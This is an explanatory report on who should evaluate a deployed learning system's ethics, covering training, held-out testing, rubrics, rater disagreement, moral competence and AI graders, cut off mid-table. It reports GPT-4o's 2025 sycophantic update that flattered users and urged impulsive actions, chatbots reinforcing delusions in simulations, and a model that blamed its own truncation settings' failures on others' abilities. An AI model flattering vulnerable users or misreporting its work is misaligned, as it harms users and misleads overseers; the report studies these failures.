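# Who should evaluate the ethical performance of a deployed learning system, and how they should deliberate

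## How is a learning system trained and then evaluated?

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from instructions written by a programmer. Developers show the program examples or score its output, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring its output closer to what they want. Such systems now screen job applications, steer cars and hold conversations, and they can treat people well or badly in doing so. Their ethical performance is how well their behaviour meets a moral standard.

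Someone has to set that standard, and someone has to apply it. The candidates include the engineers who build the system, people trained in ethics, and the people the system affects. These groups often disagree, both with one another and among themselves, so choosing judges also requires a way to settle disputes.

During training, developers adjust a system's behaviour using examples, ratings or rewards. They or others then evaluate the trained system by judging it against a standard, before or after its release.

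### A chatbot and a user in distress

Suppose a user writes to an emotional support chatbot that she has hardly slept for a week and no longer sees the point of carrying on. The chatbot could send only the number of a crisis line. It could answer warmly, ask whether she is safe tonight and keep her talking. Or it could tell her that everyone feels low sometimes.

Which of these it sends depends largely on its feedback designers, the people who decide what the system is rewarded or corrected for. They are usually engineers and product staff at the developer, sometimes advised by clinicians. If a start-up builds its chatbot on another company's general-purpose model, both firms have feedback designers. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the firm that offers the product takes on extra responsibility for checking that the product is safe in the setting where people will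 use it.

The woman who typed the message is the end user, the person who operates the system or talks to it. If the chatbot also decides which messages go to a human counsellor, she is a decision subject as well, someone about whom a system makes or informs a decision. A job applicant can be a decision subject without ever using the software. Other people have a stake even if they never open the app. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (NPR, 2026) reports on the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to OpenAI's chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. How the chatbot answered her mattered to all of them. The affected stakeholders of a system are its end users, its decision subjects and everyone else whose interests the system's behaviour affects.

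### Training towards a target

Training starts from a target. For a program that sorts photographs, the target can be a set of labels, with one right answer per picture. A chatbot needs a looser target, because a message can have several acceptable replies and many bad ones.

A modern chatbot begins as a language model that only continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name and then continued with text about executive orders and gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences. Further training also sets the tone. Lambert contrasts two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One tells the user to stop overthinking it, while the other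 calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run. Lambert treats this difference as a matter of style, but it is an ethical one when the user no longer sees the point of carrying on.

Learning from human ratings works in three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Raters, the people who judge particular outputs, then compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any reply. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores, so a rater has a 73 percent chance of preferring a reply that scores one point higher. Finally, the first model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Raters need not read any replies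 in this last step, because their judgement enters only through the score, which Lambert describes as at best a proxy for the real objective.

When a system learns from written principles, a model does much of the raters' work. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. The model drafts a reply, criticises it against one of them and rewrites it, and the rewritten replies become training examples. A language model then compares pairs of replies using the principles, and its choices replace human ratings. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's ratings are consistent but repeat any bias they have throughout the data.

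### Behaviour specifications

Developers have since expanded such lists into behaviour specifications, which are written statements of how a system should act. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish these specifications, and that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

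*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses its Model Spec both to train its models and to evaluate them. The Spec combines hard rules that no user can override with defaults that users can change, and illustrates them with pairs of compliant and non-compliant replies to awkward requests. Any employee may propose changes, and a group from several departments approves the final wording. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

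Anthropic uses a constitution directly in training its Claude models, both to produce artificial examples and to rank replies, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally favour cultivating judgement over imposing strict rules, and one of their reasons bears directly on the support chatbot. They warn that if developers taught a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even in the unusual case where this does not serve the person, the model might generalise and come to see itself as the kind of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the user's needs. They offer this as their present understanding of how training works, and they concede that rules are more predictable and make breaches easier to spot. Anyone can check whether a reply contains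 a crisis number, but someone with good judgement has to assess whether the reply shows it.

### Why evaluators hold cases back

A trained system can fall short of the specification that describes its intended behaviour. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training cannot cover every situation real users bring, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation. Someone therefore has to test the system after training.

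The basic method is to split the available cases into a training set and a test set. Developers may do what they like with the training set, and they compare models on the test set, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* ranks this split as perhaps the most important rule in the field, one of several that keep researchers from fooling themselves. If developers had trained the support chatbot on the exact text of the late-night message, a good reply to it would show only that the chatbot had memorised it. The next user will describe her trouble differently, so performance on cases left out of training is the better guide to how the system will treat her.

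Keeping the test set unseen is difficult. Language models train on a considerable share of the internet, and companies often do not disclose their sources, so test questions can enter the training data by accident. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common defence, in which the makers of a test publish one set of cases for quick experiments, keep a second set private, and replace cases over time.

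A test also becomes less reliable when a team repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of a system. Suppose a team builds twenty versions of the chatbot, each of which actually replies acceptably 80 percent of the time, and tries them all on 100 test cases. Chance alone will typically move a score about four points up or down. If chance affects each version independently, the best of the twenty will typically score around 87, and a team that reports that score will overstate the chatbot's performance by about seven points. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well such tests measure what they are meant to measure, treats this gradual selection as a form of contamination and recommends holding back some cases for later, uncontaminated evaluation.

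### The choices inside an evaluation

Testing a system on new cases guards against memorised answers. But when there is no agreed answer key, as with a reply to a distressed person, people still have to decide what counts as a good answer, and many of the choices they make look technical.

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation similar to the support-chatbot example. Its staff simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models, and scored the replies for 14 kinds of behaviour. The decision to simulate was an ethical one, because trying unproven chatbots on real people in crisis might have produced more realistic evidence but risked hurting them. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) describes choosing a test as a trade-off between the value of the information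 and the harms and costs of getting it.

A system's grade depends heavily on which cases the evaluator chooses. Transluce found that newer models respond much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle when a user asks for a story or a role-play about suicide. An evaluator who tested only obvious crises would have missed this weakness. Feedback designers face the same problem when they choose examples for a behaviour specification. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the specification's new examples have answers that nobody would dispute, so they don't teach what the company wants in difficult cases.

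The next step is to write the rubric, a scoring guide that lists what a good or bad output contains. Transluce defined its 14 behaviours with a working group of more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory. Even with an agreed list, the weights matter. A rubric for the late-night message might award 5 points for a crisis contact, 4 for asking directly whether the user is safe and 2 for responding to what she actually wrote, and deduct 2 for text that reads like a stock notice. A stock notice with a crisis number would score 5 − 2 = 3, while a warm reply that responds to her message and asks about her safety but gives no number would score 4 + 2 = 6. The ranking reverses if the designers mark the crisis contact as essential and follow one rubric-writing template that Lambert reproduces, in which omitting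 an essential item invalidates the whole answer. The warm reply then fails, and the stock notice ranks higher. Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training, so a decision like this can change what the chatbot says as well as how it scores.

Someone then has to apply the rubric. A crisis counsellor and a contract worker with no clinical background may disagree about whether a reply responds to what the user wrote, and whoever hires the raters decides whose reading counts. Transluce did most of its scoring with automated judges, which returned more than a million verdicts, and used human labels as one of its checks on them. When scoring is automated, choosing the raters means choosing who builds the judges and supplies the labels.

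Choosing the pass mark is also a moral decision. In Transluce's simulations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, against 69 to 82 percent for three older ones. The evaluators often designed the simulated users to be difficult, so these figures do not show the rate of harm in ordinary use. A developer must still decide how much is tolerable. Only some of the newest models would pass with a limit of 5 percent, while all of them would pass with a limit of 40 percent.

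### Release, and back to training

After a system has been scored, somebody decides whether to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI got this decision wrong with an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

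The tests before launch did not catch the update's sycophancy. Results on the standard test sets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and launched. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By late Sunday the company was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

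The trial users were new to the update, much as held-back cases are new to a model. But the trial relied partly on approval by click, the same kind of evidence used in training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please users. Holding cases back does not help much when training and evaluation share a faulty standard.

Evaluation continued after the release, and OpenAI used what it learned to change its release process. It began adding tests for sycophancy, committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch, and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI also lists public feedback and patterns that staff notice during testing among the usual reasons for revising its Model Spec. Training and evaluation therefore form a loop in which developers train, test and release a system, watch what happens, change the rewards, tests or specification, and train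 again.

### Who might judge

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper by philosophers and engineers, gave an early answer to who belongs in this loop. They reasoned that an artificial system has no personal motive to behave ethically, so the motive has to come from its designers, its users and the regulators whose job is to maintain order in society. Each group needs assurance that the system meets that group's concerns, so they argued that the system must behave ethically and outsiders must be able to verify that it does.

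Sorting potential judges by what they know and what they stand to lose gives a different set than sorting them by their roles around a machine. Engineers understand how the system works and which signals shaped it. Ethicists have practice in weighing moral reasons. Here, an ethicist is someone trained in moral philosophy, applied ethics or a moral tradition who is asked to judge or advise in that capacity. Affected stakeholders learn what the system's behaviour is like to live with. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* supports part of this view. It assigns different layers of evaluation to different actors and credits the public with specialist knowledge that developers lack, while holding that everyone involved shares some responsibility.

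The groups overlap, since an engineer can use the chatbot and a clinician can fall into despair. They also did not take part equally in the GPT-4o decision. The expert testers were experienced model designers who could explain their misgivings, while the company knew the trial users mainly through aggregate figures. The parents of a distressed user would have had no part in the decision, and they fit none of the three categories from 2017 unless a regulator speaks for them.

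## Why does it matter who does the judging?

If the parents of a distressed user would have reached the same verdict on OpenAI's sycophantic update as the company's staff did, including them might have been fairer but would not have changed the result. A short argument suggests that the choice of judge often does change it:

1. An evaluation compares a system's behaviour with a standard.
2. Nobody can apply a standard of moral behaviour without using judgement.
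3. Groups of people judge differently.
4. So the choice of judge partly determines the result.

The conclusion is only that the verdict depends partly on who judges. Almost any judge would fail a chatbot that urged a desperate user to kill herself. In other cases, how much the judge matters depends on how well supported the premises are.

### The missing answer key

An evaluation needs a standard. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical behaviour into machines, begins with simple artefacts. A good knife cuts well, and a good thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a set point.

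Some methods of testing rely on a moral standard even though they seem not to need one. Researchers can prove mathematically that a system obeys its specification, but Tolmeijer and colleagues note that this assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists. Researchers can also check, without a list of right verdicts, whether a system gives the same verdict on similar cases, but they have to decide which cases are morally similar. A support chatbot that answers identical messages from a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old differently is inconsistent only if age should make no difference.

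The claim that applying a moral standard takes judgement is more controversial. When a program sorts photographs of animals, whether a picture shows a giraffe is a matter of fact, and that fact limits what an evaluator can mark as correct. People disagree about whether there are objective moral values. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, so they will say that moral questions have correct answers too. For example, slavery was wrong even when most people in much of the world accepted it. On this view, a system's true score depends on the moral facts, regardless of who evaluates it.

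Even if moral realists are right that there are moral facts, evaluators still have to find out what those facts are. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that people who believe in objective morality readily admit this difficulty. Unlike people who disagree about a blurry photograph, who can look for a sharper one or ask someone who knows what it shows, people who disagree about whether a chatbot should alert a user's family against her wishes can't settle the matter just by collecting more facts about her. They also have to weigh her privacy against her safety. Still, if there are moral facts, one side in a dispute may be mistaken, so evaluators should look for judges who are likely to be right as well as judges whose interests are at stake.

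Tolmeijer and colleagues consider three substitutes for the missing answer key. Public opinion varies between cultures and is divided within countries on questions such as abortion, and the history of slavery shows that wide agreement can be wrong. Experts in ethics also disagree on fundamental issues, and some philosophers question whether they have special expertise. The law is written down, but it does not cover most of everyday morality. For example, lying is legal in most situations, but people would be outraged by a machine that constantly lied to them. An evaluator who uses any of these substitutes is relying on the judgement of the public, experts or legislators.

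### Ordinary cases

Tolmeijer and colleagues nevertheless warn against exaggerating the problem. They argue that extremely difficult moral decisions are rare in ordinary life, and that lay people and experts largely agree in many areas on what counts as decent behaviour. It makes little difference who judges in those areas.

Most people would agree on how to judge much of what a chatbot does. Nearly everyone would fail one that mocked a woman who no longer saw the point of carrying on. But Tolmeijer and colleagues add the condition that designers confine the machine to mundane situations. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot easily do that, because users talk to it about whatever is on their minds.

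Even a small share of contested cases can decide a comparison. Suppose two chatbots both behave acceptably in the 90 uncontroversial cases of a 100-case test. Any difference between their scores then comes from the remaining ten, and judges who disagree about those ten may rank the chatbots in opposite orders. As systems improve, they pass more of the uncontroversial cases, so more of the difference between them depends on the contested ones.

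### Dilemmas and benchmarks as tests

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reports that simulated dilemmas were the most popular way to evaluate machine ethics. In the best known, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, a healthcare robot could lie to a patient to get him to exercise. Engineers used such cases as a neutral and objective test. Nallur acknowledges that the choice of dilemmas may reflect the biases of the technologists who chose them, but he expects the practice to continue until someone offers another objective method.

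LaCroix and Luccioni object in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that philosophers designed these dilemmas for a different purpose. They compare a bystander who can divert the trolley by pulling a switch with one who can stop it only by pushing a person off a footbridge into its path. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, would act in both cases, because five deaths are worse than one. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing uses a person merely as a means. Most people in experiments say they would pull the switch but not push the person.

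Philosophers find the switch and footbridge trolley problems useful because the pair exposes conflicts between moral theories and intuitions. Those conflicts also make the pair a poor test of a system's ethics. An evaluator who marks pushing the man off the footbridge as the wrong answer learns whether the system agrees with Kant, which is worth knowing only if Kant was right.

LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. A benchmark is a set of test cases with an agreed way of scoring them. In their view, people who build ethics benchmarks assume moral realism without arguing for it. They prefer to speak of a system's values, because that leads people to ask whose values they are. Their argument is more convincing against a single score for how ethical a system is than against a narrow test, such as Transluce's count of replies that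 reinforce delusions. The makers of such a test can say what harm they are looking for and who chose it, and others can dispute the choice.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters of them compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgement of crowd workers or experts. More than half used artificial dilemmas, and 96 percent used a fixed set of cases. *Beyond Verdicts* points out that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. An evaluator who wants one right answer must therefore combine conflicting verdicts, and different ways of combining them give different answers.

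They propose to ask instead whether a system is reasonable. A reasonable system reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. This standard makes the choice of judge less critical, since people who disagree about the best reply to a suicidal user may still agree about which replies are unacceptable. The choice still matters because somebody has to set the limits of the range. Evaluators might disagree, for example, about whether a stock notice with a crisis number is a cautious reply or abandons the user.

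Rubrics raise the same problem. MoReBench, a benchmark that scores models' moral analysis against rubrics, produced a sceptical assessment of their abilities. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examined that result and traced part of it to the rubrics' wording and coverage rather than the quality of the models' analysis. The people who wrote the rubrics had therefore influenced the result.

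### Do different raters produce different models?

The choice of judge should also have an effect in training, where raters' verdicts shape the system. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each of them five prompts about gender with a language model's replies. The model had no safety filtering, so the raters saw many problematic replies. They rated each reply on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

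The groups judged the replies differently. Men rated them 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so a person's group only weakly predicts how they will judge.

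Ali and colleagues then trained a separate version of each of seven language models for each group, using equal numbers of ratings, and compared the results. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Feedback compared | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
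| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences, of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, are statistically significant but small compared with the effect of training itself. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the effects of women's and men's feedback. The effects were also specific. For example, women's feedback on toxicity made no significant difference to emotional awareness. The experiment covered two countries and one sensitive subject, so it is better evidence that the rater's group can matter than of how much it matters in general.

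Ali and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the trained models, and found 85 percent agreement between its scores and the judgements of human experts. So "more emotionally aware" here means more aware by the standard of GPT-4o-mini and those experts, and the result does not by itself show that liberal, White and female raters make better teachers. Conservative and Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original replies than the groups they were compared with. If those participants had scored the trained models, the ranking might have been different, but the experiment did not test this.

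### When the same people train and test

A developer can hide the choice of judge by using the same judge for training and testing. Suppose the designers of the support chatbot decide which messages it should pass on to a human counsellor. They train it on their decisions, then test it on 100 new messages that they mark themselves, and it agrees with them on 95. The test is sound in one respect, since the chatbot had never seen these messages, but the high score shows only that it has learned to decide as the designers do.

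Now suppose that people who have been through such a crisis judge the same 100 messages, and the designers agree with them on 80. How often the chatbot agrees with these people depends on which five messages it judges differently from the designers.

If all five fall among the 80 undisputed cases, the chatbot contradicts both groups there. It also follows the designers in all 20 disputed cases, so it agrees with the affected people in 80 − 5 = 75 cases. If all five fall among the disputed cases, the chatbot sides with the affected people each time, because a yes-or-no question leaves no third answer. It then agrees with them in 80 + 5 = 85 cases. In general, if *x* of the five departures fall among the disputed cases, the number is

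(80 − (5 − *x*)) + *x* = 75 + 2*x*.

If the departures are distributed at random, on average one in five will be on a disputed case, and the affected people would accept 77 decisions in every 100. Depending on how many departures are on disputed cases, a chatbot that passed its test with 95 percent makes between 15 and 25 decisions in every 100 that the affected people would reject.

More training on the same feedback does not solve this, because a chatbot that matched the designers perfectly would still agree with the affected people in 80 cases. If the earlier version had sided with the affected people in five disputed cases, training it to match the designers perfectly would raise its test score from 95 to 100 but lower its agreement with the affected people from 85 to 80.

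The calculation assumes that each group has a single verdict on each message, which real groups seldom have. It also doesn't show that the affected people are right. The designers might have good reasons in all 20 disputed cases, but the developer can't tell from their test whether they do, because it contains only their own verdicts. The developer has to ask somebody else even to find the disagreement.

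Researchers often do not report whose judgement a system has learned. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed several dozen papers on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and punishments. In most of the papers, the researchers did not say whose ethics the program was supposed to follow. Among the others, it was the designer, developer or researcher in four papers, a human expert or demonstrator in three, a team of humans and machines in three, the program's user in two, and a person who co-operated with the program in two.

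The standards could be quite arbitrary. Two papers used a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts counted as unethical. A program can master that rule without anyone learning much about its ethics. Vishwanath and colleagues warn of "anecdotal ethics", methods built around their developers' moral sensitivities, and urge researchers to state their ethical assumptions. They are also cautious about leaving the choice to users, because that moves responsibility away from the developer and too many settings could make the system tiresome to use.

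### Right answers for the right reasons

A judge who only marks outputs can also miss what a system based them on. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues argue that evaluators should look beyond moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and test for moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

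Two support chatbots might both respond to a message about an overdose with a crisis number and a question about the user's safety, one because the message contains the word "pills" and the other because the user appears to be in danger. They perform equally well on this message, but they would respond differently if someone asked how to get a dog to swallow its pills, or if a user said goodbye in words that no filter would catch. Competence therefore matters for predicting how a system will behave in untested situations.

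Moral understanding is hard to test for. Haas and colleagues describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. Language models are trained on the standard moral tests and the commentary on them. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that evaluators should use unseen questions and ask each one in different forms. In one case, models gave opposite answers to identical questions when researchers asked for a short reply instead of offering multiple choices.

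Evaluators should also vary the details of a case, some that matter morally and some that do not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent system should change its verdict when the surprise party is added, but not when only the weekday changes.

A test of competence gives the judge more ways to influence the result than a test of performance, in which the judge marks outputs. Before a competence test begins, the judge has to decide which details should affect the system's answers and which should not. Some details are easy to rule out, such as the day of the week. But a chaplain and a secular counsellor might disagree about whether a support chatbot should speak differently about suicide to a user who says she is religious. The same chatbot would then pass one's test and fail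 the other's.

The judge also has to examine reasons. Almost half of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed asked models to justify their verdicts, and 39 percent assessed the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the stated reasons actually led to the verdict. Almost all the papers also gave the models cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 percent of the model's work for it. To find out whether a chatbot notices a warning sign, an evaluator would have to hide one in a long and otherwise ordinary conversation, and would need to know what real warning signs look like.

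Different questions about a system's morals call for different judges. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate two tasks that evaluators often confuse. In the first, the model has to predict how a population π would answer a moral question *q*, by matching the probability P(*j* | *q*, π) of each possible judgement *j*. In the second, it has to reach a judgement by valid argument from the principles of a particular moral theory. A model can succeed at one task and fail at the other. It might correctly predict that 70 percent of a population would approve of an action but have no argument to offer, or argue faultlessly from utilitarian principles to a conclusion that most of the population rejects. Evaluating the first task requires a good sample of the population, while evaluating the second requires someone who can check moral arguments. In both cases, someone must first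 choose the population or theory.

Philosophers who study the same generation of models disagree about how morally competent the models are. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), thinks that current systems probably reason about morality better than the median human. May does not believe they are morally competent. The disagreement is partly about evidence. Lazar is impressed by how sophisticated and sensible the models' answers are, while May wants tests that show whether relevant reasons produced those answers. Lazar also distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand moral reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says that his group has mostly studied the ability. A chatbot could explain why it should not flatter a vulnerable user and then flatter her anyway, so someone still has to judge its conduct.

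Judges will still disagree in some cases even if tests are better designed. Haas and colleagues count moral pluralism, the variation in moral standards between cultures and areas of life, among the main obstacles to evaluating systems used worldwide. According to UAB Reporter, they suggest that a global initiative to develop culture-specific tests of moral competence may be the answer.

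## What can engineers judge, and where do they fall short?

Engineers are usually the first to judge a system, because they test it while building it. Suppose the support chatbot answers a suicidal message by saying that everyone feels low sometimes. Almost any reader can see that the reply is bad, but only someone with access to the system can find out why the chatbot gave it, how often it does so and how to stop it.

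### What access lets engineers find out

The developer's engineers can search the training data for similar replies and check whether raters scored them highly. They can also examine the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. These may help them tell whether the chatbot reacted to the word "pills" or to signs of danger.

Engineers can also rerun the conversation. If the chatbot gives the dismissive reply 2 percent of the time, an outsider who sends the message 20 times has a 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 percent chance of never seeing it. An engineer who sends the message 1,000 times can expect about 20 dismissive replies, enough to show that the reply is a recurring problem rather than a one-off, and to check later whether a repair has worked.

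Engineers also know how tests go wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the text other models could produce that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator who made the same mistake with the support chatbot might conclude that it ignores suicidal users when the test had cut off its replies.

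Engineers can also repair the faults they find. A bereaved parent could have condemned the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but only OpenAI's staff could trace the fault to a reward signal and restore the earlier version.

### Do engineers notice ethical problems?

Engineers can know what a system does without noticing that something is wrong with it. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) studied how people notice such problems by watching 23 participants, including 12 workers in the field and eight students, think aloud as they planned a machine-learning project. The project was for a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to detect faces and then pick out repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour.

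Boyd gave everyone the brief and 171 photographs, selected so that 89 percent appeared to show white people and 71 percent men. Eleven participants, assigned at random, also received a datasheet, a document describing a dataset's origin, contents and limits. They could read in it that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male, and that the people photographed had not necessarily consented to publication.

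The participants worked for about 25 minutes. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with their plans and only at the end asking outright whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
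| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one person who never raised an issue had a datasheet but didn't read it. The result favours datasheets, but the groups were small. Even if the datasheet had made no difference, random assignment would have put at least seven of the eleven people who spoke up unprompted into the datasheet group about 15 percent of the time. Boyd adds that people without a datasheet may have noticed problems but thought them irrelevant to the task. She ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

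The recordings give some idea of how a datasheet can help. One participant joked while reading the sections on restrictions and confidentiality, and kept saying he or she didn't care. The participant then read that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them, said "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," and began to think beyond the immediate task.

Participants questioned the photographs more often than the project itself. Fifteen mentioned discrimination from unrepresentative data, and nine mentioned the privacy or consent of the people pictured. Seven worried about the high stakes of facial recognition, especially for someone it wrongly identified. Only five mentioned shoppers' privacy, and hardly anyone objected to predicting crimes.

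Participants could know about a problem and still miss it. One mentioned a well-known project on bias in facial recognition before opening the photographs, then looked at them and called the data "almost uniformly distributed".

The participants also differed in what they noticed. One imagined police mistaking an innocent shopper's wallet for a gun. Another was willing to accept more false alarms because missing a thief would be worse. They had the same brief, and they could not use their technical knowledge to decide how to weigh a stolen ring against a frightened customer.

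### Four objections to engineers as judges

Boyd's participants gained nothing by approving the project. Engineers at a developer may have spent months on a system and may own shares in the company, so they have a stake in the system's release. A harmful release can also hurt the company. One participant argued that a boycott over a racist system could cost the shops more than the thefts. But fear of hurting the company works best against harms that reach the news, and gives less protection to a user who never learns that the chatbot misread her message. Engineers' stake in the release is a good reason not to give them the last word on it, but their findings should still be considered.

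Engineers also tend to come from a narrow range of backgrounds. Boyd did not ask participants about race or gender, but she reports that three appeared to be women and that none was Black, although Black women suffer most from the errors of facial recognition. Documentation can partly make up for this. Asking engineers about ethical issues can also help, since all twelve people without a datasheet had named an issue by the end of the interview. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because a question on every form could produce a habitual "no". But a datasheet can only mention problems that somebody has thought of, and a homogeneous team may leave out the ones it overlooks.

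Another objection is that engineers judge what they can measure. Boyd's participants suggested many ways to change the demographic mix of the photographs, from collecting more to artificially darkening the skin in existing ones. Only two considered a specific remedy for the privacy problems. Boyd's question invited ideas about better data, so the contrast is probably exaggerated. Hong and colleagues see a similar habit across the field, where benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. In their own tests, the models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at work that called for judgement. A developer who tests only what is easy to grade will therefore tend to see the system at its best. Still, without measurement nobody would find a fault that appears in 2 percent of conversations. It makes more sense to keep measuring and let people who understand the harm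 decide what engineers should count, as the clinicians in Transluce's working group did.

The last objection, which engineers have made themselves, is that they seldom meet the people their systems affect. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI*, a report by Irina Shklovski's team at the University of Copenhagen with the Association of Nordic Engineers and other groups, records what professional engineers said at an online hackathon in September 2020. They described a gap between what society means by words such as fairness and dignity and the precise terms engineers work in. They also didn't know who was accountable for the results, or to whom. The report recommends that engineers talk to stakeholder groups while designing a system, and warns that the profession cannot carry all the responsibility.

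These engineers had chosen to attend an ethics event that an engineers' association helped run, so they may have been more concerned than most of their colleagues. Their complaint is still plausible. Boyd's participants had to imagine the shopper and the police officer, and they imagined them very differently. Meeting some shoppers would have given them better information, but it would not have shown them whose interests should come first.

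### AI models as graders

Engineers judge a chatbot by choosing a rubric and having an AI model apply it to the chatbot's replies, most of which the engineers do not read. The grading model typically receives the user's message, the chatbot's reply and one criterion, and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict.

An AI grader still depends on the judgement of several people. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI graders on replies to users with psychosis. The researchers consulted five clinicians on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Two people without clinical training then applied the criteria to 64 replies and settled their disagreements together. The researchers assessed the graders against these agreed verdicts.

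They measured inter-rater agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person and an AI grader each flag 10 replies out of 100. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the replies by chance. If they actually agree on 92 percent, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56. Even with 92 percent agreement, the grader has missed four of the ten replies that the person flagged.

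| Compared with the agreed human verdicts | Kappa |
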